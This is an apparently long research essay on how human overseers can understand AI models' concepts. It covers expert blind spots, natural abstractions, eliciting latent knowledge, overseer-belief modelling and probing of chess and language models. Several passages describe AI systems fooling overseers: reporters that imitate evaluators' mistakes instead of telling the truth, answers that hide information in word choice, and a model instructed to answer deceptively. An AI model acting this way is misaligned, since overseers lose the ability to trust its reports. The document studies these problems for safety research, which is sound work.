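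Specialists also know things about one another that outsiders can't learn from their papers. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming a link between gamma-ray bursts and the gravitational waves he believed he had detected earlier. Collins writes that to an outsider the paper looks as if it might deserve a Nobel Prize. But none of the gravitational-wave physicists Collins asked had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility with them. This is a practical example of a philosophical problem, how a layperson can know which expert to trust.

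### Does talk replace practice?

Collins and Evans's *strong interactional hypothesis* holds that someone could in principle learn a field's language so well, without ever practising in the field, that no test using language alone would distinguish that person from a practitioner. If this is true, overseers would not need to be able to do what a model does to discuss it competently.

Some evidence comes from imitation games with blind people, who spend their lives hearing sighted people talk. Few sighted people have the same exposure to conversation among blind people. As the hypothesis predicts, blind people were much better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind (86% versus 13%, according to Collins).

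Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, got a less encouraging result. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe crossing a street, once as themselves and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges decided which descriptions were genuine, and were right 59% of the time. Sighted judges did better than chance at telling blind pretenders from sighted people.

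Thirty-nine of the judges were sighted professionals who teach blind people to get around, with 13 years' experience on average. The researchers expected them to be better than other sighted people at telling real blind people from pretenders. They measured this ability as d′, which is zero for someone who is guessing. Blind judges scored 0.94, the professionals 0.68 and other sighted people 0.44. A judge with no bias towards either answer would be right about 68%, 63% and 59% of the time at these scores. The difference between the professionals and the other sighted judges was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). The professionals may have had a modest advantage that the study was too small to confirm, but years of contact with blind people hadn't made them as good as the blind judges.

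The two kinds of game differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Judges in the original game ask their own questions and can follow up on a suspicious answer, while judges in the modified game only read a finished description. Some of these judges may also have relied on length, since blind people's genuine descriptions averaged 338 words and the sighted pretenders' averaged 184.

Researchers also disagree about how far talk can substitute for practice. Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people with deeper practical involvement tend to understand a field better. Collins and Evans reply that such people usually hear more of the field's conversation too, so the finding doesn't show that practice itself was necessary. This objection is fair, but it makes their hypothesis very hard to test, because a defender can always attribute an outsider's failure to too little conversation.

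### What experts expect of beginners

Experts could make the novice's job easier by explaining their reasoning in familiar terms. To do this well, they need to know which parts a novice will find difficult.

People tend to overestimate how much others share their knowledge. Tullis and Feder (2023) note that teachers of many subjects and age groups overestimate what their students know. Their paper, *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, reports four experiments in which people studied trivia questions and repeatedly estimated how many novices would know each answer. What the participants had learned distorted their estimates. Warning people about the bias does not seem to help (Pohl and Hell, 1996).

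In 1999 Hinds studied a related problem, the *curse of expertise*, which arises when experts predict how well novices will perform a task. The management website Think Insights reports as the main result that experts were overconfident about the novices and expected them to make fewer errors than they did. According to OpenSesame, a company that sells online courses, two attempts to correct the predictions failed. One asked experts to recall how long they had taken to learn the task, and the other gave them a list of difficulties that beginners commonly have. OpenSesame advises trying a course on real students, which for an expert's explanation would mean checking whether novices can use it.

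Teachers are an especially good test because their job is to explain things to novices. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) describes a study in which 105 school teachers ranked mathematics problems from easiest to hardest for their students. Some problems were equations in symbols, some described an equation in words, and some told a story. In half the categories, the unknown was the result of the calculation, and in the other half it was the starting quantity.

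Suppose someone works six hours, gets $5 in tips and takes home $41, and a student has to find the hourly pay. The student can subtract the tips and divide by six without writing any algebra. The equation 6*x* + 5 = 41 has the same answer, and a mathematician may find it simpler because there is no story to interpret. Most high school teachers also thought the equation was simpler. But students who had taken a year of algebra solved over half of the word problems and fewer than 30% of the equations.

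The 30 middle school teachers, who had studied less mathematics at university, predicted the students' difficulties well. Their ranking of the six categories had a correlation of 0.73 with the students' results, equivalent to putting 13 of the 15 pairs in the right order. For the 39 high school teachers, the correlation was zero. Nathan and colleagues call this an *expert blind spot*, where people with advanced knowledge assume that what organises the subject for them will also make it easy to learn.

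The two groups of teachers differed in more than their knowledge of mathematics, such as in the ages of their students, and may have seen different mistakes. *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, a study by Nathan and Petrosino, partly deals with this problem because its 48 participants were still training to teach. Those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems. The belief is also common. In an earlier sample of 67 teachers, 76% wrongly expected equations to be the easiest problems (Nathan, 2004). In *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning* (Nathan and Koedinger, 2000), the predictions of teachers and education researchers closely matched the order of topics implied by textbooks, so some may have absorbed the belief from those books.

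Nathan and colleagues see the same mistake in the "New Math" movement of the 1950s, when American academics tried to rebuild school mathematics on set theory and number theory, the foundations that organised the subject at university. The reformers wrongly expected that children would understand mathematics once they saw its logical structure. Critics at the time also complained that nobody had trained the teachers properly, so the blind spot was probably only part of the reason the reform failed.

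### Steps that experts leave out

An expert who knows exactly what novices need may still be unable to provide it. Nathan and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought aloud while solving problems. Novices work through a problem deliberately and can remember and report the steps. With practice, some steps become automatic, and experts remember little of carrying them out. Even an honest, patient expert can therefore leave gaps in an explanation without noticing. Chess masters have the same trouble describing their chunks.

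Researchers try to recover missing steps with *cognitive task analysis*, a family of structured interviewing methods. An interviewer might take the expert through a particular case instead of asking for a general account of the job, and ask at each decision what the expert noticed, what else seemed possible, and what would have changed the choice. The interviewer often needs to know something about the field to notice that a step is missing, so a person with interactional expertise would be well suited to this work.

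### From human experts to AI models

In all these experiments, even the most ignorant novice had a lot in common with the expert. Both were human, had similar senses, shared a language, and usually cared about similar things. The gap between a model and its overseers could be wider.

Collins and Evans discuss Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. They argue that we would fail to understand it more because of the company it had kept than because of its body. A lion that grew up among lions would have a language suited to lions' lives, but a talking cub that grew up among people could learn to discuss chairs, even though its legs are the wrong shape for sitting on one. On this argument, a language model that learned from human writing is more like the cub, and AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, is more like the wild lion. Collins doubted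 that computers could join a human community in this way, and wrote in 2016 that fluent speech from a computer was "a distant dream". Language models have since become fluent, but as the "sentiment neuron" shows, a model's concept can still differ from the human concept we name with the same word.

Fluency also makes bad reasoning harder to spot. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) compares ChatGPT's answers about gravitational waves with those of a chatbot based on ten papers from viXra, an online archive with many fringe papers. ChatGPT agreed with specialists. The other chatbot said that LIGO had detected real signals but rejected the standard explanation that they were ripples in spacetime. The researchers warn that such a system could mislead people because it sounds professional. A reader who lacks the concepts to assess the physics would be much like the social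 scientists who gave everyone similar marks.

Training could make this worse. The neuroscience experiments suggest that if developers reward a model for explanations that satisfy non-specialists, it might learn to add irrelevant technical detail, extra length and empty labels. Human experts may pick up the same habits, but usually not from thousands of rounds of feedback that rewards pleasing the listener.

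Overseers would also find it hard to learn a model's concepts the way Collins learned physics. He talked with a community of physicists who could correct him when he misunderstood. If only one model has a concept, there is no such community. Collins's knowledge also became partly outdated within about ten years, and developers replace their models much more often.

In other respects a model is a better subject than a human expert. Barish had limited time for a sociologist's questions, but an overseer can ask a model the same question in a thousand ways, or ask it for explanations for listeners at different levels of expertise and test which ones work. This helps most when the overseer already knows what to ask, and Collins needed years among physicists before he could ask about power recycling. Researchers can also examine a model's activations while it answers, and nobody could do anything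 comparable with Barish. If a model leaves steps out of its account of its reasoning, as experts often do, its activations may still contain some trace of them.

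## Theoretical arguments about matching and translating concepts

An overseer can use a model's activations only if someone can convert them into concepts the overseer already has. This would be fairly easy if models and people tended to form the same concepts, but could be very hard if they didn't.

### Why different minds might reach the same concepts

According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has done most to develop, the world favours some concepts over others, so very different minds that study it should end up with many of the same ones. A sealed box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone who wants to predict how the gas will behave needs little more than its temperature, pressure and volume. A machine that learned about gases would have the same reason as people to use these quantities.

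Wentworth and David Lorell proved a precise version of this idea in *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies* (2025). Suppose a person watches a bent coin land thousands of times and splits the results into two halves. Either half is enough to work out the coin's bias, and once the bias is known, the first half doesn't help predict the second. Now suppose a machine models the same results with its own hidden quantity *M*, perhaps a detailed map of the metal in the coin. If knowing *M* also makes the two halves independent, then *M* must determine the bias.

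The proof starts by fixing *M*. The two halves are then independent, so the biases calculated from them are independent too. But these biases are always equal, and independent quantities are always equal only if neither varies. Fixing *M* therefore fixes the bias. Real data give only approximate estimates, and the theorem allows for small errors.

The theorem is encouraging because it doesn't require the machine to think like a person. But it assumes that both make the same predictions about what they observe, which is false when the model predicts better than its overseers. Many concepts that matter to overseers may also lack the two special properties. For example, nobody can tell whether a trial was fair from an arbitrary half of the transcript. Finally, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and that translation could be too complicated for anyone to find.

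### Do models' representations grow alike?

Other researchers have tested whether models' representations converge. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether items that one model represented as close neighbours were also neighbours in the other. Better language models agreed more with the vision models. The researchers suggest that fewer representations suit a model that must do many tasks, and that larger models are more likely to find them. But the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether the remainder was noise or a real difference.

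More recent results are mixed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues converted one model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent pieces of text, into another's without training on any matched pairs. The converted embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that some standard measures give larger networks higher similarity scores just because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the same items still tended to be close neighbours in different models.

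These studies compare models with other models, nearly all of which learned from text and pictures that people made, so the agreement between them may come from this shared material as much as from the world. To find out whether models converge on *human* concepts, researchers have to look for those concepts inside the models.

### Why models might move away from human concepts

Hewitt and colleagues argue against the view that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models grow, which they call "automatic convergence". Its supporters point out that language models could once barely write a coherent paragraph and now write good poetry and code. Hewitt and colleagues reply that one meaningless word in a prompt can still change a model's response drastically, in ways people can't reason about. They also expect the gap to widen once models surpass people, because those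 models will do things that people don't yet know how to do.

Neither side's argument is conclusive. Supporters of automatic convergence treat a model's humanlike writing as evidence that it thinks in human concepts, but a model could write like a person without thinking in those concepts. Hewitt and colleagues assume that greater ability requires new concepts, but sometimes it doesn't. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone, and AlphaZero's surprising queen move combined ideas strong players already had. Strange errors don't settle the matter either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that image classifiers can be reliable enough for real use even though they make mistakes no person would make.

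Carlsmith also gives a better reason to expect some overlap. Language models begin by learning from a vast amount of human writing, so they need to understand words like "honesty" and "helpfulness" early in training. People often recognise the representations that researchers find when they inspect models, but Carlsmith admits that researchers are more likely to notice and report these than unrecognisable ones.

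A model that learns from human writing may learn the wrong version of a concept. Leo Gao's *Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023) uses trees as an example. People decide whether something is a tree by a procedure that a good fake can fool. A model that predicts what people write needs a copy of that procedure, and has much less need for a concept of what is actually a tree. Gao hopes that some concepts are universal enough for a model to learn what actually fits them as well, but expects models' own concepts to drift further from ours as the models become more capable.

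An AI's concepts may differ from ours more in some areas than in others. John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) traces much of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis. He gives that view a 10–20% chance of being right, and says that if it is right, a 99% probability of catastrophe seems reasonable. In a less sweeping reply, Yudkowsky says that an AI might well have a concept of electrons, because it helps to predict the natural world. He expects larger differences in concepts about what actions are possible, and the largest in concepts that depend on the mind that holds them, such as "easy to understand", because a machine may have nothing that corresponds to effort.

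This is a serious worry, because overseers ask whether a plan is easy to check, or whether people would approve of it, more often than they ask about electrons. However, other participants in the same discussion pointed out that an AI could learn such concepts as facts about people. Someone studying an intelligent alien species could learn what the aliens find easy without finding the same things easy. An AI that needs to predict people would have a strong reason to learn such facts about them.

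An AI model's concepts will most likely match its overseers' concepts in some areas but not others, with the largest differences in specialised fields. The overseers would then need a translator for the concepts that don't match.

### Two models of one world

Christiano has stated the translation problem formally. A person's model of the world has four parts:

- *S*, the set of possible histories of the world, described in the person's concepts
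- *P*, how probable the person thinks each history is
- Ω, the set of possible observations, such as videos
- *O*, a rule that gives the observation each history would produce

The AI has its own versions *S*′, *P*′ and *O*′. It shares the observations Ω with the person but describes histories in its own concepts.

The correct translation is a map *c* from the AI's histories to the person's. To answer a question honestly, the AI would work out in its own terms what probably happened, apply *c*, and answer from the result. The AI can also map its histories to the person's indirectly, by predicting what video a history would produce and then what a person who saw the video would conclude. Christiano calls this indirect map *c*\*.

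The two maps agree when observations are reliable but can differ when they are not. Suppose a thief has hacked a camera so that it shows a cat in an empty room. The AI's history includes the hacking, so *c* translates it as "the camera is showing a fake cat". The indirect map *c*\* translates it as "there is a cat in the room", because that is what a person would conclude from the video.

Even the correct map *c* must leave out whatever the person has no concept for. Christiano imagines an AI that builds tiny machines unknown to its overseers. In the translated history, people seem to be in control of events, although the machines could easily overpower them. Christiano originally considered this a severe problem but tentatively came to think it manageable, because things we can't understand harm us only through effects we can understand. For example, if the machines biased people's brains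 slightly toward making more paperclips, people could ask about the bias without understanding the machines. The harm could take decades to appear, but Christiano argues that an AI that deliberately causes such harm must already be reasoning about those long-term effects, so the task is to get it to report that reasoning.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including facts that people can't observe, *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Their example of the diamond in a vault works like this:

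1. Developers train a *predictor*. It receives the start of a video and a planned series of actions, and predicts the rest of the video.
2. They add a *reporter*, a second system that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond safe?"
3. People label cases they understand, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match their labels.
4. The developers then use the reporter to judge plans that people can't assess.

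The developers want a direct translator, which uses *c*. They might get a human simulator, which uses *c*\*. Here is how the two would answer in four cases:

| What happens | What the camera shows | People's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A robber walks out with the diamond | An empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
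| A robber leaves a crooked photograph in its place | A crooked photograph | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A robber feeds the camera a perfect fake image | The diamond | No reliable label; people would say "safe" | Stolen | Safe |

People can label the first three cases correctly, and both reporters answer all three correctly, so training on those labels doesn't favor either reporter. People can't label the fourth case correctly, because its video looks exactly like the one where nobody enters.

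Training then produces whichever reporter is easier to find. If the predictor represents the vault as billions of particles, a direct translator has to find the diamond among them. A human simulator might be simpler because it needs only the predicted video and a model of how people interpret videos. Christiano found this argument plausible but shaky, partly because the correct map *c* might be simple too.

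### Proposed remedies and the replies to them

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did this work, offered prizes in early 2022 for training methods that would produce a direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win, a proposal had to survive all the counterexamples the researchers had already published. A counterexample here describes a possible world in which the method would produce a bad reporter.

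People could improve the labels by staging thefts that fool others, since they would know how to label those thefts correctly. But training might then produce a simulator of a cleverer person, who would notice all the staged tricks and still miss a better one. AI assistants could help people find more tricks, but developers have a limited budget for training them, and the predictor may represent a trick that assistants trained on that budget can't explain.

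Developers could also train on labels of varying quality and ask the reporter to extrapolate to a perfect evaluator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes this approach with language models. The model learns to adjust its answers to the stated quality of the evaluator, and after training, developers ask for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea and objected that the reporter might learn only how each real evaluator behaves. Because no training label came from an ideal evaluator, we couldn't predict what such a reporter would do when asked to please one. The newer method relies on evidence that language models often have relevant knowledge they don't reliably express, which makes success more likely but doesn't resolve the objection.

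Several remedies are meant to make direct translation easier than simulation. Developers could penalise complicated or slow reporters, but this favours simulation if honest translation is more complicated or slower. They could also penalise reporters that rely on the final video instead of the earlier calculations that led to it, but this could fail if the predictor computes what people will believe before it computes what is true.

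A more ingenious proposal relies on continuity. Imagine a robber who hides the theft by raising a screen that shows a film of the diamond. Raising it takes one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so the camera misses it. A direct translator answers "stolen" all ten times. A human simulator answers "stolen" nine times and then "safe", although almost nothing has changed in the vault. Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's activations barely change. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes its meaning, so a direct translator's answers would jump as well.

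Another idea is to reward a reporter if its answers help a second AI reconstruct the predictor's activations. True answers should be more useful for this than guesses about what people believe. But the reporter could hide information in its choice of words. If developers removed that choice, the reporter could still encode information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

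Developers could instead train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. The first predictor might be simple enough for honest translation to be easy, and each later reporter would need only a small update. This fails if a predictor starts to use an entirely new way of representing the world. An honest reporter would then need a whole new translator at once, and adding a human simulator for the new part might be easier. The resulting reporter could be honest about some things and not others.

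A final proposal avoids the need for translation by rewarding the predictor for using concepts that people can recognise. In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, researchers replied that this could rule out the concepts that make the predictor accurate. Developers who didn't accept the restriction would then have stronger systems. A predictor might also develop parts that look meaningful to people but contribute little to its predictions.

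These counterexamples describe what could happen, and the researchers say that such situations may never arise in practice. Most of them also assume that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating honestly. Theory alone can't establish whether this is true of real networks, but if it is usually false, several of the remedies might work well.

### A proof that behaviour is not enough

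A theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives part of the argument a firmer basis. The paper defines an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable. It represents the world as a network of variables that cause one another, some of which the developers can't observe, and examines what feedback can guarantee.

One example from Friedl and colleagues is an AI that judges whether code is correct. A human engineer provides the training labels, and every label is right. The AI could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. Both get a perfect score in training, but they give different answers on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, and the training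 method does not favor any AI over another when both perform perfectly in training, then the method may produce an AI that imitates the evaluator.

The outcome is worse if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes *during* training, because an AI must then reproduce those mistakes to get the highest possible score. Every fully capable AI will therefore be an imitator.

The first result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, and it doesn't cover methods that examine a model's activations. The result is still worrying because the problem arises even when the AI and its developers describe the world with exactly the same variables, as the researchers assume. An ontology mismatch would presumably make the problem harder.

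### What an overseer's feedback reveals

Developers may be able to learn more from mistaken feedback if they know what caused the mistake. For example, an overseer with good values may give a bad plan a high score because they have a false belief about it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling what the overseer believes the AI did.

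Their mathematics separates three things: what an AI's behaviour was actually like, what the overseer thought it was like, and how much the overseer cares about each feature. The overseer's score depends on the believed features, but the value of the behaviour depends on the real ones. One of their examples concerns a vulnerability in code that a human evaluator fails to notice. Here is a simple case of the same kind, with an overseer who gives a program 1 point for working and takes off 3 for a security hole:

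| Program | Real features | Features the overseer believes it has | Overseer's score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, no hole | Works, no hole | 1 | 1 |
| B | Works, obvious hole | Works, has a hole | −2 | −2 |
| C | Works, hidden hole | Works, no hole | 1 | −2 |

Ordinary training uses the scores as given, so it rewards program C as much as program A. But someone who knows what the overseer believed can infer from A's score that working is worth 1 point, and then from B's score that a hole subtracts 3. If that person also knows that C has a hole, they can conclude that its real value is −2, even though the overseer gave it 1.

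This calculation depends on program B. Without it, the overseer would never believe that any program has a hole, so the scores would be the same whether the penalty for a hole was 3 points or 300, and the value of C would be unknown. Lang and Forré call the uncertainty that remains after all the feedback the *ambiguity*. If program C were missing too, the penalty would still be unknown, but this wouldn't matter for the only program left.

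The general condition has the same form. Let *r* be a list of how much the overseer values each feature. Let *E* calculate scores from *r* using the believed features, and let Λ calculate real values from *r* using the real features. The ambiguity disappears exactly when every change to *r* that leaves the scores unchanged also leaves the real values unchanged, meaning that Λ*r* = 0 whenever *Er* = 0. In practice, overseers must sometimes recognise each feature that matters, but not necessarily every time.

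The method requires developers to have a full list of the features the overseers care about, which is difficult when the overseers' concepts are incomplete. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing a longer list, as long as it can express everything in the true list, including what the overseers believe. They suggest building the longer list from the internal representations of a large AI model. For example, a model might have no single feature for "security hole" but have several more specific features that together express that concept.

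With a longer list, more values also have to be determined from the feedback, which can bring back the ambiguity. In the example, someone still had to know that program C had a hidden hole. If only the AI knows this, developers need to read it from the AI's representations, which is close to the ELK problem. The approach helps most when developers can identify the facts but don't know how much people care about them. Developers who know they have a human simulator can also put it to good use by having it predict the beliefs that the approach needs.

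### How a layperson can choose an expert

An overseer with no translator is in much the same position as an outsider reading Joe Weber's paper on gravitational waves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this position in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asking how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five possible sources of evidence: the two experts' arguments, their track records, their interests and biases, the opinions of other experts, and assessments by people qualified to judge the two experts' expertise.

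A layperson usually can't check the premises of an expert's argument, but can see whether one expert answers another's objections. Goldman recognised that this is weak evidence, since an expert who answers smoothly may only be good at debating. Overseers can easily have two models argue thousands of times. But if developers have trained the models to persuade people, a convincing argument is weaker evidence that the model is right.

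Other experts' agreement is useful evidence only if they form their opinions at least partly independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Even a thousand followers' agreement is no evidence that the guru is right, because they would agree even if the guru were wrong. Suppose instead that a second expert would agree with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 30% of the time when the first is wrong. The second expert's agreement then triples the odds that the first is right, because 0.9 is three times 0.3. A follower would agree 100% of the time in both cases, so a follower's agreement doesn't change the odds.

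Agreement among copies of one model is much like agreement among the guru's followers. Agreement among different models may not be much more informative if they learned from similar data. If models do converge on the same representations, this may make them easier to translate, but it also makes the models' agreement less informative, because they could have converged on either the truth or a shared mistake.

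Qualified assessors are scarce for a model that outperforms every human specialist. People can still test it on questions with known answers, but they can't certify its judgement on questions that nobody else can answer. Its biases are also difficult to assess because they come from its training, whereas a layperson can ask who pays a human expert. Developers know more about what they rewarded than anyone knows about a human expert's upbringing, but ELK shows that the same rewards can produce two very different reporters.

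Track records are the most promising source of evidence about whether to trust an expert. Goldman points out that a claim only experts can assess today may become one that anyone can check. A layperson can't calculate the date of an eclipse decades away, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps predicting eclipses correctly has earned some trust, even from people who don't understand the calculations. Models can build these records much faster than people, because overseers can set them thousands of problems and check the results.

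A track record includes only cases that people could eventually check. A reporter that has correctly described every theft people could detect might be a direct translator or a human simulator, and its record would be the same either way.

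## Inspecting models for human and non-human concepts

Researchers might be able to learn things from a model's activations that they can't learn from its track record. They have spent years searching activations for concepts people already have, and have more recently begun to look for signs of concepts people lack.

### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one concept in a model's activations. A researcher could use one to test whether a chess network represents the fact that the player to move still has both bishops.

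1. The researcher collects thousands of positions and labels each one "yes" or "no".
2. The network processes each position, and the researcher records its activations at one layer as a list of numbers *z*.
3. A training procedure finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that make *w*·*z* + *b* high for the "yes" positions and low for the others. The network itself doesn't change.
4. The researcher tests the probe on new positions.

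If the probe does well, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The weights also give a direction in activation space, which researchers can use as a concept vector.

A probe can score well for uninteresting reasons, such as memorising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control task, a check in which researchers give words random labels. If the probe learns the random labels as easily as the real ones, its high score is weak evidence about the model.

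Even a careful probe can find only concepts that the researcher already has, because it needs human labels. It also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, points out that later layers may not use what a probe reads from an earlier one.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the information a probe reads from a model can differ from the information that affects the model's answers. Their probe reads truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model, while the model follows an instruction to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the activations into 16,384 *features* with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild activations by combining a few directions from a large dictionary.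 They then ranked the features in two ways, by how well they lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%. The gap between the first two groups was smaller (12% against 8.5%) when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The probe therefore identified features that affected the model's answers, but it was a poor guide to which ones mattered most.

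A probe may also measure something other than the concept it is named for. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows how this can happen without any loss of accuracy. Let *T* be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let *N* be the same for the food. A probe that computes *T* + 0.5*N* gives 1 or 1.5 to every review that praises the service and 0 or 0.5 to every other review. It separates the two groups perfectly, but its score also changes when only the praise for the food changes.

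Klein found that a probe trained to read one concept can also respond to another that correlates with it in the training examples. When opinions of food and service agreed in 90% of the training reviews, rewriting a review to change only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score most of the way from bad to good, or the reverse. For the most accurate probes on one model, the shift was 54% to 83% of that distance, compared with 2% to 28% when opinions of food and service were unrelated in the training reviews. So if a concept read from a model seems to differ from the human one, the cause may be the probe's training examples rather than the model.

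### Human concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known search for human concepts in a game-playing network. The researchers probed a network trained without any human games. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with handwritten evaluation rules, and added 116 of their own. They trained separate probes for each of the network's 20 layers and for many stages of its training. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw board, an untrained network and random labels.

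They found many human concepts. Most were hard to detect until about 32,000 of the million training steps. From then on, detection accuracy rose quickly through roughly the first ten layers and usually levelled off in later layers.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from human concepts alone. When they used only the number of each type of piece, the best-fitting values for the knight, rook and other pieces came close to those in beginners' books after about 128,000 training steps. King safety and mobility started to matter later in training than the value of the pieces. This is somewhat better evidence that AlphaZero uses these concepts than a probe's accuracy is, but it is still a correlation.

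One probe estimated Stockfish's overall score for a position, and a few of its estimates were badly wrong. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore a capture that is about to happen, because another part of the program looks ahead. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to do some of this looking ahead itself. If they are right, the two programs' scores for a position mean slightly different things, and the difference appears only in certain positions. This is the second of the four kinds of difference, in which two parties use one label for different sets of cases.

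AlphaZero's preferences also varied between training runs. After the first moves of the Ruy Lopez opening, one run put 89% of its preference on one reply for Black, and another put 93% on a different reply. Many human experts consider the two replies equally good. An overseer who had learned one version's habits could not assume that the next version shared them.

The researchers learned little about the later layers from these probes. They also used a method that finds recurring patterns in activations without human labels, and most of the patterns from later layers remain unexplained. Schut and colleagues later extracted concepts from AlphaZero that people did not already have.

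### What happens in deeper layers and on shuffled boards

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of chess network, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. They probed four of its 18 layers (2, 5, 10 and 15) for six concepts that experts had labelled in a standard collection of positions. One was the knight outpost, a square deep in enemy territory where a knight is hard to dislodge.

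Lomasov and colleagues' best method recognised well-defined concepts with about 80–85% accuracy in the early layers. By layer 15, accuracy had typically dropped to 50–65%, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do and that the deeper layers, which have more influence on the choice of move, become "alien".

The results don't establish that the deeper layers use concepts of their own. The early layers are close to the raw board, and the study reports no comparison with an untrained network, so some of the early success may reflect how easily a probe can find these concepts in any encoding of the board. Accuracy may drop in the deeper layers because the network uses a concept to choose a move and then discards it, or because those layers keep the concept in a form that these probes can't read. If the deeper layers do use their own concepts,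 that would be the first kind of difference, a concept that one side lacks, but low accuracy on six human concepts doesn't show what those other concepts are.

The study's second test used Chess960, a variant of chess that shuffles the pieces on each player's back row at the start, so that memorised openings are useless. Strong players chose and labelled 240 positions for it. Here are the results for probes trained on standard chess, using the most accurate of the study's three methods:

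| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 86% | 75% |
| Knight outposts | 84% | 72% |
| Kingside pawn advances | 85% | 76% |
| Queenside pawn advances | 83% | 77% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78% | 71% |
| Control of the centre | 77% | 73% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20%, but in their full results, which cover all three methods, it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. They take the drop as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns and doesn't really understand the concepts.

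Klein's experiments suggest another explanation. Knight outposts in ordinary games tend to occur with particular pawn arrangements, and a probe trained on those games could learn the arrangement along with the outpost. The probe would then fail on shuffled boards even if the network's concept was sound. Training the probes on 240 Chess960 positions didn't help much, but 240 is a very small training set.

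If the network depends on familiar arrangements, it is like human masters in that respect. But its concept of an outpost would then cover fewer cases than the definition a human teacher gives, which is again the second kind of difference. An overseer who tested the network only on ordinary games could easily miss this difference.

### Categories and typical examples

Language models learn from human writing, so their categories should be closer to ours than a chess network's. Lomasov and colleagues cite research by Shani and colleagues (2025), who compared language models' categories with people's using data from classic psychology experiments. In those experiments, people sorted everyday things into categories such as birds and furniture, and rated how typical each one was. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, although they know both are birds.

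Shani and colleagues grouped words by the similarity of the models' embeddings. The groups matched the human categories much better than chance, but the embeddings were only weakly related to people's ratings of how typical each word was of its category. The researchers argue that models tend to form compact categories, whereas people keep distinctions that make their categories less compact but more useful in different situations.

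This is a mild example of the second kind of difference, because the categories mostly match and differ mainly in which members are central. It could still matter to an overseer who checks whether a model understands "dangerous chemical", because they will probably try the most typical examples, and the model may treat borderline ones differently. However, distance between embeddings is only one measure of typicality. A model might represent typicality in some other way, and might give quite human ratings if asked.

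### How to detect a missing concept

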